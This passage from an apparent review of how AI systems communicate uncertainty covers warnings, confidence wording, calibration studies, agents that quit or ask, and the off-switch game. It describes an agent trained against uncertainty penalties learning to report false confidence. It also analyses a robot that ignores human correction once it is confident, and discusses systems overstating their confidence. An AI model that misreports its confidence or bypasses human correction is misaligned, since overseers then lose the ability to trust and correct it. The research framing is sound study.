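One remedy is to issue fewer, more specific warnings. Suppose the system in the 1,000-case example has its threshold raised so that it flags only 60 cases, 30 of them real errors. If users then act on 90% of the flags because half of them turn out to be right, they catch 27 errors, and the total cost is 108 + 23C. At C = 100, this is 2,408, compared with 3,150 when users ignore half of the original 150 flags. However, the higher threshold leaves 20 errors unflagged instead of ten. If users check every flagged case, the change therefore raises the total cost from 1,300 to 2,120.

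The 90% figure is an assumption, and none of these studies tested how response changes as flags become rarer. Weak evidence supports telling the user specifically what to do. In Biswas and Lin's data, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.23 times as high for answers that suggested checking or confirming something as for other answers, a stronger association than for uncertain wording. A flag could also name the problem, such as "the lower left of this image is blurred; repeat the scan". This is easier to act on than a general caution, but the system has to be able to identify the source of its uncertainty.

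Another option is to require a check before the user can continue. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*, a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. The software blocked most attempts to prescribe a blood thinner together with an antibiotic that can dangerously increase its effect. Clinicians who encountered the block dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% for those who didn't. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

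A required check therefore suits cases where a delay does little harm or where someone can quickly override the block. The check also has to require thought, since ticking a box can become as automatic as closing an alert. Software can instead ask people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, one of several techniques known as cognitive forcing. Biswas and Lin cite earlier work suggesting that such techniques can reduce overreliance, though they take extra effort. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a study in which holding people accountable for accuracy also reduced overreliance.

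An organisation can also send flagged cases to a second person whose job is to examine them, so the decision no longer falls to a doctor who has no time to act. If this specialist costs twice as much per check as an ordinary reviewer, examining all 150 flagged cases costs 600. At C = 100, the total is 1,600, still less than the 2,000 for having ordinary reviewers check everything. The specialist remains worthwhile up to a cost of about 6.7 per check, more than three times the ordinary price.

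*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång et al., 2023) reports a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that supports directing extra attention in this way. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a second radiologist read only those that the software scored as highest risk. Each group had about 40,000 women. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other, and the AI group required 44% fewer readings. But the score measured the risk of cancer, not the software's uncertainty. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so we can't credit the higher detection to the routing alone.

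A second person helps less if they see the same warning in the same stream of false alarms. In the San Francisco overdose, the pharmacist was supposed to be an independent check on the doctor, but dismissed the alert just as the doctor had. The nurse who gave the tablets, a further safeguard, wondered about the dose, but when she scanned the barcodes, the software confirmed that 38½ tablets matched the order.

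## The objection that warnings are misread

A doctor who notices a warning, believes it and acts on it may still act wrongly because she misunderstood it. She may take "possibly malignant" to mean a 10% chance when the system's estimate was 40%, or decide that a scan is safe because no warning came with it. A doctor who ignores a warning is usually no worse off than she would be without it, but one who misreads it may be, because she may drop checks that she used to make.

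### What people understand by "likely" and "possible"

In 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack, but a reader at the State Department had understood them to be much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

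Defining the words in advance doesn't reliably prevent misreading. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, tested how the public reads these terms in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers thought the probabilities were closer to 50% than the climate scientists intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought their estimates closer to the official meaning.

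Misreading a system's stated confidence can change decisions. Suppose an engineer should accept an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. If the system assigns its answer a 95% probability and describes it as "very likely", but she takes that to mean 75%, she will reject an answer she should have accepted.

Language models may also choose the wrong words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, presented as output from a forecasting program. The models chose one of seven terms for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was, which are separate matters, as the earlier rain forecast example showed. A score from 0 to 1 measured whether a model kept its stronger terms for higher figures.

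GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, well ahead of the next model at 0.78. It scored only 0.37 on uncertainty, where no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling terms such as "somewhat certain", whatever the data showed. Giving them exact summary figures didn't help, which suggests they had trouble choosing words rather than doing the arithmetic.

The uncertainty scores probably make the problem look worse than it is. The scoring penalised models for leaving terms unused, although even the vaguest forecasts in the test were too precise to be called "completely uncertain". Measuring uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. Developers can also avoid the problem by having ordinary code pick the term from a fixed table.

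### What readers infer from an explanation

Most chatbot answers come without a probability, so readers have to judge the system's confidence from its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well readers do this. People read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and the questions were academic multiple-choice questions or trivia.

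The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. Their ordinary explanations did not convey this signal to readers, whose estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. Readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how confidently it was worded. Readers responded sensibly to the wording, with estimates rising from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". But they trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of about nine words. A hedge at the start of a long, fluent answer may therefore have less effect than the same hedge alone.

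The researchers then used their existing ratings to estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did match, such as those for "I am not sure" when internal confidence was low. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the ordinary explanations.

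But readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. As in the earlier income-prediction experiment, they could tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know enough to correct them.

Hedged wording can introduce errors. In one example, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answers that they then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it writes that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader might dismiss the correct answer because of this invented reason. A model should therefore give a reason for its doubt only if it has one.

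### Displays that reassure instead of warning

The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues shows how a display meant to encourage caution can do the opposite. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions. A quarter of the 192 participants saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of three displays:

- a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step
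- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain

Participants could open links in the AI's answer or search the web before deciding.

| | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Individual words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | no clear change | 31.8% | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | no clear change | 24.7% | no clear change |
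| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. Word-level shading raised agreement with both the AI's right and wrong answers, so it brought no gain in accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that such shading offers "local reassurance". If a few words are red, readers may conclude that the system rates the rest as reliable.

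That would be a mistake, because the shading came from the probability of each word, which is an unreliable guide to whether a fact is right. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

People who saw the step-by-step diagram opened far fewer links but agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw no display. One said they did not check because the AI tool already summarised "all key information".

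These results are only suggestive. Agreement rose by less than six percentage points, and the researchers compared many outcomes, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The three displays also differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the scores, so it is hard to attribute the results to the level of detail alone. Better scores might also have led to better decisions. One participant noticed that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers".

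### When no warning looks like a guarantee

Even if every flag is accurate, people can wrongly assume that a case without one is correct. Suppose a team checks all 1,000 cases in the earlier example, at a total cost of 2,000, and catches every error. The developer then adds flags, and the team starts checking only the 150 flagged cases. It saves 1,700 on checks but misses the ten unflagged errors, which cost 1,000 each, so its total cost rises to 10,300.

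The team mistakenly treated the 1.2% error rate among unflagged cases as zero. At these stakes, leaving an unflagged case unchecked costs about 12 on average, six times as much as checking it.

Smaller lapses are expensive too. If the team skips only a tenth of the unflagged cases, it saves 170 on checks but loses an average of 1,000 to missed errors. If reviewers check every case but pay less attention to the unflagged ones and miss a fifth of the errors there, two errors get through and the total cost doubles to 4,000.

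The same flags would cut costs from 50,000 to 10,300 for a team that had been checking nothing. To judge a warning system, an organisation therefore has to know how many errors it flags, what people did before they had it, and which of their old habits they keep.

Research on misinformation suggests that people do misread missing warnings in this way. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines. People who saw these warnings rated the headlines without them as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, presumably because a headline with no label could then be one that nobody had checked. News headlines are very different from medical scans, so a hospital would need to test whether its own staff make the same inference.

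### How calibrated confidence can mislead a careful reader

Someone who understands exactly what "50%" means can still fail to make the best decisions. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider a person who makes yes-or-no decisions using an AI's probability and her own confidence, which may rest on information the AI lacks. They call her rational if higher confidence from either source never makes her less willing to act. They prove that even when the AI is perfectly calibrated and her own confidence ranks cases in the right order, there may be no rational rule that gives the best possible decisions.

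The table below adapts the smallest example in their proof, with invented percentages. It divides 600 patients into six groups of 100 and gives the percentage of each group who have a disease.

| Doctor's own suspicion | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | no patients | no patients |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no patients |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, 120 of the 300 patients it rates at 40% have the disease. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, since the disease rate is 20% when her suspicion is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high.

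If unnecessary treatment and missed disease are equally bad, the best policy is to treat every group whose disease rate is 80%, which gets 480 of the 600 decisions right. But a doctor with a high suspicion would then have to treat when the AI's estimate is 40% and not when it is 50%. She would have no reason to do that unless she had seen this table. The best rule that avoids such reversals gets 420 decisions right, compared with 360 for following either the AI alone or her own suspicion alone.

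The AI's 50% is an average over two very different groups of patients, and the doctor's suspicion ranks those groups in the wrong order. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI's figures separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would then report either 20% or 80% for every patient, and a doctor who treated at 80% would get all 480 decisions right. The system would need the doctor's view as an input before it reported a figure.

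The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not that they are common. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a test with 703 people who played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could revise the guess after seeing a calibrated AI's estimate. The researchers controlled how well players' confidence aligned with the AI's by biasing which cards the players saw. When players' first guesses were poor, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group.

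That comparison is hard to interpret because players in different groups also saw different evidence. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers left the cards unchanged and adjusted the AI's figures to fit players' own confidence, which improved decisions by only about two percentage points. The adjustment removed only part of the misalignment, so a better one might help more.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes it possible to learn the best decision policy more efficiently, which adds a theoretical reason to pursue alignment. The evidence so far suggests that calibration alone doesn't guarantee good joint decisions, but it doesn't show that calibrated figures usually do harm.

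### Whether a system should exaggerate its confidence

If people give good advice too little weight, overstating its confidence might help them. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes from census data. People answered each question, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answer. In early trials they changed their answer only about half the time.

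The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to find the confidence levels that would lead to the most accurate final answers. These levels were higher than the true ones. When new participants saw the exaggerated levels, their accuracy improved on nearly all the tasks. In a follow-up with people in the UK, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities than with the original levels.

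The conditions favoured exaggeration because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. On paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64% of the time. If people follow such advice in half of cases, chosen at random, they are right about 77% of the time. Following it in 70% of cases raises this to 82%. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, the same increase in following advice lowers accuracy from 92.5% to 91.5%. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or people who had used a system long enough to learn how it behaves.

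Another experiment found the opposite. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. When its stated confidence averaged 70%, its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. The gain was 7.2 points when stated confidence averaged 80%, and 6.5 when it averaged 60%. People also accepted more bad advice from the overconfident AI, and only 26% of them noticed that it was overconfident.

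Exaggeration therefore seems to help when people underuse an accurate adviser and to hurt when the adviser is less reliable. A developer rarely knows in advance which case applies to a particular user, since the same chatbot may be more accurate than a patient but less accurate than the patient's surgeon.

Exaggerating confidence is also hard to reconcile with honesty. A system that reports 92% when its own estimate is 75% makes a false statement about itself, even if its users decide better on average. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their AI can mislead users and say that their methods aren't ready for practical use. Some users may need the true figure. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses nine, people should act only at 90% confidence or more. A user who sees 92% would act, and would lose an average of 1.5 points each time because the true chance of being right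 is 75%.

Disclosing the exaggeration might make it honest, but it might also remove the benefit. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told people whether the AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on their answers. About 74% of those with the overconfident AI now recognised its overconfidence, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more good advice. Their results were no better overall.

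An honest way for a developer to get people to give good advice more weight is to leave the probability unchanged and add a recommendation. A system could report "75% likely to be right; people working alone get 64% of these right" and suggest following the advice unless the user has specific evidence against it. Neither experiment tested this approach, but it would give users a true reason to rely on the system more.

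### Ways to reduce misreading

The simplest remedy is to test a signal on the people who will use it. Developers can ask readers how likely they think each answer is to be right, as Steyvers and colleagues did, and calculate calibration error and AUROC from those estimates. If the model's AUROC is 0.78 and its readers' is 0.59, most of the signal is not reaching the readers. The test should also record whether people check less than before and whether their decisions improve. Without those measures, Villavicencio and colleagues would have missed the fall in outside checking.

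Printing numbers next to words takes little effort, and the climate study supports it. "Likely (66% or more)" is less open to interpretation than "likely", though readers may still misunderstand what the percentage refers to. For example, "70% confident" could mean the chance that a diagnosis is right or the chance that a treatment will work. "Of 100 diagnoses like this one, about 70 are right" makes it clear that the number refers to the diagnosis.

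For questions with a fixed list of answers, a system can show a prediction set, which contains the options that conformal prediction has not ruled out. A doctor might see "eczema or psoriasis" for one patient and five possible diagnoses for another. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial of such sets. People were more accurate when the size of the set varied with the model's uncertainty than when the size was fixed, though both kinds of set had the same coverage guarantee.

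Other trials have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) found that the sets offered some advantage on images unlike the training data, but on easy images they did no better than showing the model's top guesses, and sometimes worse. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024) found that people performed better when they had to choose from the set than when they could override it. That rule would be dangerous in a hospital if the set omitted the right diagnosis, because a doctor who recognised it could not select it. People can also misread a set with only one option as certain, although the guarantee covers only the average case and fails under distribution shift.

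In long answers, readers also need to know exactly what is in doubt. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 people to mark anything that seemed uncertain in AI-written articles. The participants marked single dates, whole paragraphs and contradictions between sentences. One noticed that an article said an object had been observed in 1054 but "first detected" in 1968. Shading single words would show such a contradiction poorly.

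The researchers then built a display that picks out the passages most in need of attention, explains the concern about each and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, it made checking more efficient and less tiring than confidence cues alone. The test was small and didn't involve high-stakes decisions.

A system should also explain what the absence of a warning means. In the 1,000-case example, it could print "no warning; about 1 in 85 cases like this is still wrong" on each unflagged case. It should use a different label, such as "not assessed", for inputs on which nobody has tested the signal, such as scans from a new machine. Otherwise a doctor can't tell whether the lack of a warning is good evidence that the output is right or no evidence at all. The 1-in-85 figure needs regular updating, because a distribution shift could make it badly wrong.

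### Uncertainty that a number cannot express

Some uncertainty concerns how to interpret a situation rather than how likely an outcome is. Flynn (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, summarises an argument by Sylvie Delacroix and colleagues that much professional judgement involves this kind of uncertainty. A doctor may suspect that a patient is experiencing domestic abuse, or a teacher may wonder whether a student has misunderstood a text or read it from the perspective of a different culture. Delacroix and colleagues call the uncertainty hermeneutic when a situation allows several legitimate interpretations, and they argue that expressing it as a percentage makes the situation seem clearer than it is.

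The argument goes a little too far if it rules out numbers in such cases altogether. Whether a patient is experiencing abuse is a matter of fact, and a doctor can reasonably estimate how likely it is. But the doctor can't work out from that probability whether asking about it now would endanger the patient, or how to ask.

An accurate number can also distract from the more important question. Suppose a system reports with 97% confidence that a patient's wrist is fractured. That figure may be perfectly calibrated, but it gives no information about how the fracture happened, and a busy doctor might take it as a sign that the case is straightforward. In Flynn's example of a more useful message, the assistant advises the doctor to pay attention to social context and ask open-ended questions.

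Delacroix and colleagues want doctors, teachers and judges to decide together which kinds of uncertainty an AI system should express in their field, and in what language. Flynn's summary mentions no trial of this approach. Vague prompts to "consider the context" could become as easy to ignore as a standing disclaimer. To avoid that, a hospital could ask its doctors to specify which findings should trigger a prompt, then test whether the prompt changes what doctors ask their patients.

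## Systems that stop, ask or defer when uncertain

A warning fails if the reader ignores or misreads it. Software that acts on its own uncertainty can avoid both problems. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills, and its developers require 99% confidence in the account number before any transfer. If the agent's confidence is 70%, the software holds the payment. It applies the limit as strictly to the ten-thousandth payment as to the first, and it can't treat 70% as near-certainty.

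An agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks at its work, so its uncertainty has to govern what it does next. It can continue, gather information, ask, hand over the task or stop. The best choice depends on why it is uncertain, which a single confidence score can't show. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking the user when an instruction has several readings, searching when a fact is missing, and repeating a query when a tool is unreliable. If an earlier mistake may have affected later steps, the agent should go back and plan again.

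AI agents still need to estimate their uncertainty when they can search. Yona and colleagues call uncertainty the "control layer" of an agent, because the agent must estimate its own reliability to decide when to search and whether to trust a result that contradicts its answer.

Automatic control also adds new ways to fail. Developers may set the confidence threshold badly, or the model may not act on its stated confidence, which is a reason to have a separate program enforce the threshold. A mistake can spread through later steps before the model's stated confidence falls, and the fallback action can do harm. Every request for help returns the decision to a person, who may be as tired or confused as anyone else who reads warnings.

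### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all of 50 steps succeed is

0.99^50 ≈ 60.5%.

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish about 8% of 50-step tasks without an error. To finish 95% of them without an error, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time at each step.

Small errors in confidence compound over many steps. If an agent states 99% confidence at each of 50 steps but is right only 97% of the time, multiplying its stated figures gives a 60.5% chance that every step succeeds, but the true chance is about 22%.

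The steps of a real task are not independent, because each one builds on what the agent did before. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. The chance that both succeed is 25% if the steps are independent, 50% if the same coin toss decides both, and zero if the second succeeds only when the first fails. An agent that reports 50% at each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, so good calibration at every step doesn't guarantee a good estimate for the whole task.

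Errors often cluster in particular runs. Suppose 90% of an agent's runs contain no errors, while in the other 10% it misunderstands the task and gets a tenth of its steps wrong. Its average reliability per step is still 99%, but about 90% of its 50-step runs are free of errors, rather than the 60.5% expected if errors were independent. Clustering also makes a warning more useful, since stopping the bad runs early would prevent nearly all the errors with little effect on the good ones.

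Lin and colleagues measured the clustering of mistakes in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks in which an expert program can tell whether each step took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted a 49% chance that the model Qwen3.5-9B would make no such mistake, but the actual figure was 62%. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

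An error doesn't always ruin a task. For example, an agent that opens the wrong file can close it. Multiplying the chances of avoiding an error at each step therefore gives the chance of a run without errors, which can be well below the chance of eventual success.

### Warnings that come too late

Suppose a travel agent program misreads "next Friday" at step 3. The later steps find a flight on the wrong date, check that it fits the budget and book it. Because none of these later steps looks doubtful, a confidence score at the end may be high.

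In ALFWorld runs that contained a mistake, the first one came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama-3.1-8B. On average, both models stated about 85% confidence in that step. The published averages suggest that Llama stated similar confidence on ordinary steps, so it would have been hard to single out the mistake with a confidence threshold.

In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent returned to where it had been before the mistake, measured by how many steps the expert program still needed. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent repairing the damage, since each run was limited to 50. Both models are small, and stronger ones may recover better. But extra steps can't undo some mistakes, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person.

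Recording an agent's doubt about an early guess can keep the agent from later treating that guess as fact. Agents usually keep a history of what they did and saw, but not of how sure they were. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) had agents record a confidence score and a reason for any doubt at every step, and kept both in the history. If confidence fell below a threshold, usually between 80% and 100%, the agent generated three revised proposals that addressed the stated concern. If it was still unsure, it reread its full history.

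In ALFWorld, this reduced the calibration error of the agent's final confidence from 0.306 to 0.174. Recording the doubts without the revision step reduced it further, to 0.109. When Zhang and colleagues treated a run as only as reliable as its least confident step, the full method's error fell to 0.093. The agent's confidence therefore became more realistic on average, but these figures don't measure how many irreversible mistakes the agent would have caught in time. The method also can't react to a mistake that the model makes with full confidence.

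### Tests of uncertainty estimates for agents

Research on this problem is recent. Lin and colleagues surveyed 120 papers and found almost no work on agents before 2024. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) sets two goals for the field, which are to estimate uncertainty at each turn and over the whole run. The whole-run estimate should be higher on runs that fail. It has to cover the user's messages and tool results as well as the agent's own actions, and it should be able to fall when the agent learns something, such as when a customer confirms a travel date.

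Most tests so far use AUROC to measure how well a signal separates successful runs from failed ones.

| Test | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, customer service tasks, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 | Token probabilities | 0.47 to 0.66 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Lin and colleagues, household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | Stated chance of success | 0.53 |
| | Number of steps taken so far | 0.76 |
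| Lin and colleagues, household tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | Stated chance of success | 0.29 |
| | Number of steps taken so far | 0.77 |

In the household tasks, a simple step counter predicted success much better than the models' own forecasts, because successful runs tended to finish early. Llama's forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. The counter was no better than guessing, however, when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions that took it fewer than three steps on average, and there the model's forecasts ranked its runs better.

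Forecasts also became too optimistic late in a run. On the household tasks, Qwen's stated chance of success was on average 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Most runs still going near the limit are likely to fail, and the forecasts didn't fall enough to reflect this. An average over the whole run would hide much of the problem, because the early and late errors partly cancel out.

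Better methods account for how steps depend on one another. In *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), Ma, Cao and colleagues treat a run as a network in which doubt about one step passes to later steps that rely on it. The method gives heavy weight to repeated actions and error messages. In tests on six open models and three sets of tasks, its average AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 by model and was the highest of the six methods tested for every model. The gains over the best alternative were modest, such as an increase from 0.694 to 0.718 for MiniMax-M2.7.

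The method also detected failures earlier than the other methods when given only the beginning of a run. Ma and colleagues found that the riskiest steps in failed runs were spread throughout instead of clustering near the final answer. Their own risk score identified those steps, so this is weaker evidence than independent labels would be. Still, like the ALFWorld results, it suggests that a check at the end comes too late.

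Compute and model access limit the choice of method. The network method uses token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Comparing repeated answers doesn't require them, but taking ten samples at each of 50 steps means 500 generations. Repeating a whole run may be impossible, because the first run can change something the second depends on, such as by deleting a file.

Developers can also use uncertainty in training, for instance by rewarding an agent for being less uncertain. Lin and colleagues warn that the agent may then learn to report less uncertainty without removing the cause. An agent that loses points for every question it asks could avoid the penalty by checking the account number in another document, or by reporting 99% confidence instead of 70%. If the training system doesn't distinguish between these, it will reward both. One remedy is to base the reward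 on outcomes, so that the agent gains credit for stopping when the run would have failed and loses credit for stopping when the run would have succeeded.

### Telling agents that they may quit

The simplest way to make an agent more cautious is to tell it when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models with 144 tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. A language model simulated the tools. Each task left out important information. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two.

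Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. One didn't mention quitting, another allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. A language model then graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17. In the Bitcoin example, an agent with this permission noted the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address. The detailed instructions raised safety by 0.40 on average and reduced helpfulness by 0.03. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64. This table gives results for five of the 12 models.

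| | Tasks quit with detailed instructions | Safety, before / after | Helpfulness, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 / 2.22 | 1.05 / 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 / 1.87 | 1.16 / 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 / 1.14 | 1.06 / 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 / 2.11 | 1.96 / 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.78 / 0.81 |

The safety gain is partly a result of how safety was scored. An agent got full marks if none of its completed actions was risky, so one that quit before acting got full marks automatically. The small loss of helpfulness is more informative, but the models averaged only about 1 out of 3 to begin with, so their scores could not fall far. The tasks also favoured quitting because all of them were ambiguous, and an assistant that abandoned 72% of ordinary, clearly worded tasks would be of little use.

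Even without the option to quit, GPT-5 was safer than most of the other models were with it, and it was also the most helpful. This suggests that it would be better to aim for models that are safe and helpful without having to quit. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that quitting is a crude response when a short question would settle the matter.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut, who supervised the project, writes that the experiment also can't separate the effect of quitting from that of a general instruction to be careful. Plaut plans to add a comparison of the two.

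### The theoretical case for asking

Some uncertainty can't be resolved with the data a system already has. Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and then finds a vase in the way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it needs information from someone else.

Many learning algorithms have an agent try each action and observe the result. Plaut's "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why this can fail. The agent chooses once between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can learn which is which only by trying one, and then it cannot switch. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here without outside help or some further assumption.

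Plaut and colleagues studied an agent that can ask a mentor to show it what to do in the current situation. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks when a situation is unlike those it has met before. They proved that the number of requests and the total reward lost compared with the mentor can both grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if some errors are irreversible. If requests grew with the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 times in its first million (0.1%).

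The proof depends on several assumptions:

- A mentor is available whenever the agent asks.
- What the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar situations, though less reliably as the similarity falls.
- The agent can measure that similarity perfectly.
- The behaviour it has to learn is simple enough to satisfy standard conditions in learning theory.

Plaut considers perfect measurement unrealistic. Similarity can also mislead. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly treat them as alike. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it does not protect against the mentor's mistakes.

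An experiment with the video game CoinRun shows how hard unfamiliar situations can be to detect. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They let the agent ask an expert to take over, but several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer it played, the more likely it was to get help. This worked because running to the wall only wasted time, but it would be a poor rule for an agent whose mistakes did immediate harm.

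If no mentor is available, the agent can fall back on an action known to be safe. Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent can still learn this way by acting only in fairly familiar situations and gradually working out in which of those it should stop acting. Their result assumes that danger increases gradually as situations become less familiar. It also assumes that each new situation is independent of the ones before, which is rarely true during a long task.

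### Uncertainty about what people want

A system with goals of its own might conceal its uncertainty and never ask. Plaut proposes training agents to be uncertain about their objective from the start, so that asking helps them achieve it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyses this idea using a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The robot's objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

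Acting at once is worth the average of U, the action's value to the person, and switching off is worth zero. If the person always allows good actions and blocks bad ones, waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Waiting is therefore never worth less than acting or switching off, and it is worth more whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

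The table shows the value of each choice to the robot when the action is worth either +10 or −10.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

The robot gains less from waiting for the person's decision as its own confidence rises. If the person is always right, waiting gains 4 points at 60% confidence but only 0.1 at 99%, so even a small penalty for delay could outweigh the gain. If the person is wrong 5% of the time, the robot does better to ignore them once its confidence exceeds 95%.

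If the robot's confidence is accurate, it is right to act without waiting for the person, because it makes fewer mistakes than the person does. But suppose it is 99% confident and actions like this are good only 80% of the time. Acting is then worth 6 on average and waiting is worth 7.5, yet the robot still acts. Overconfidence therefore removes the robot's incentive to accept correction when correction would help.

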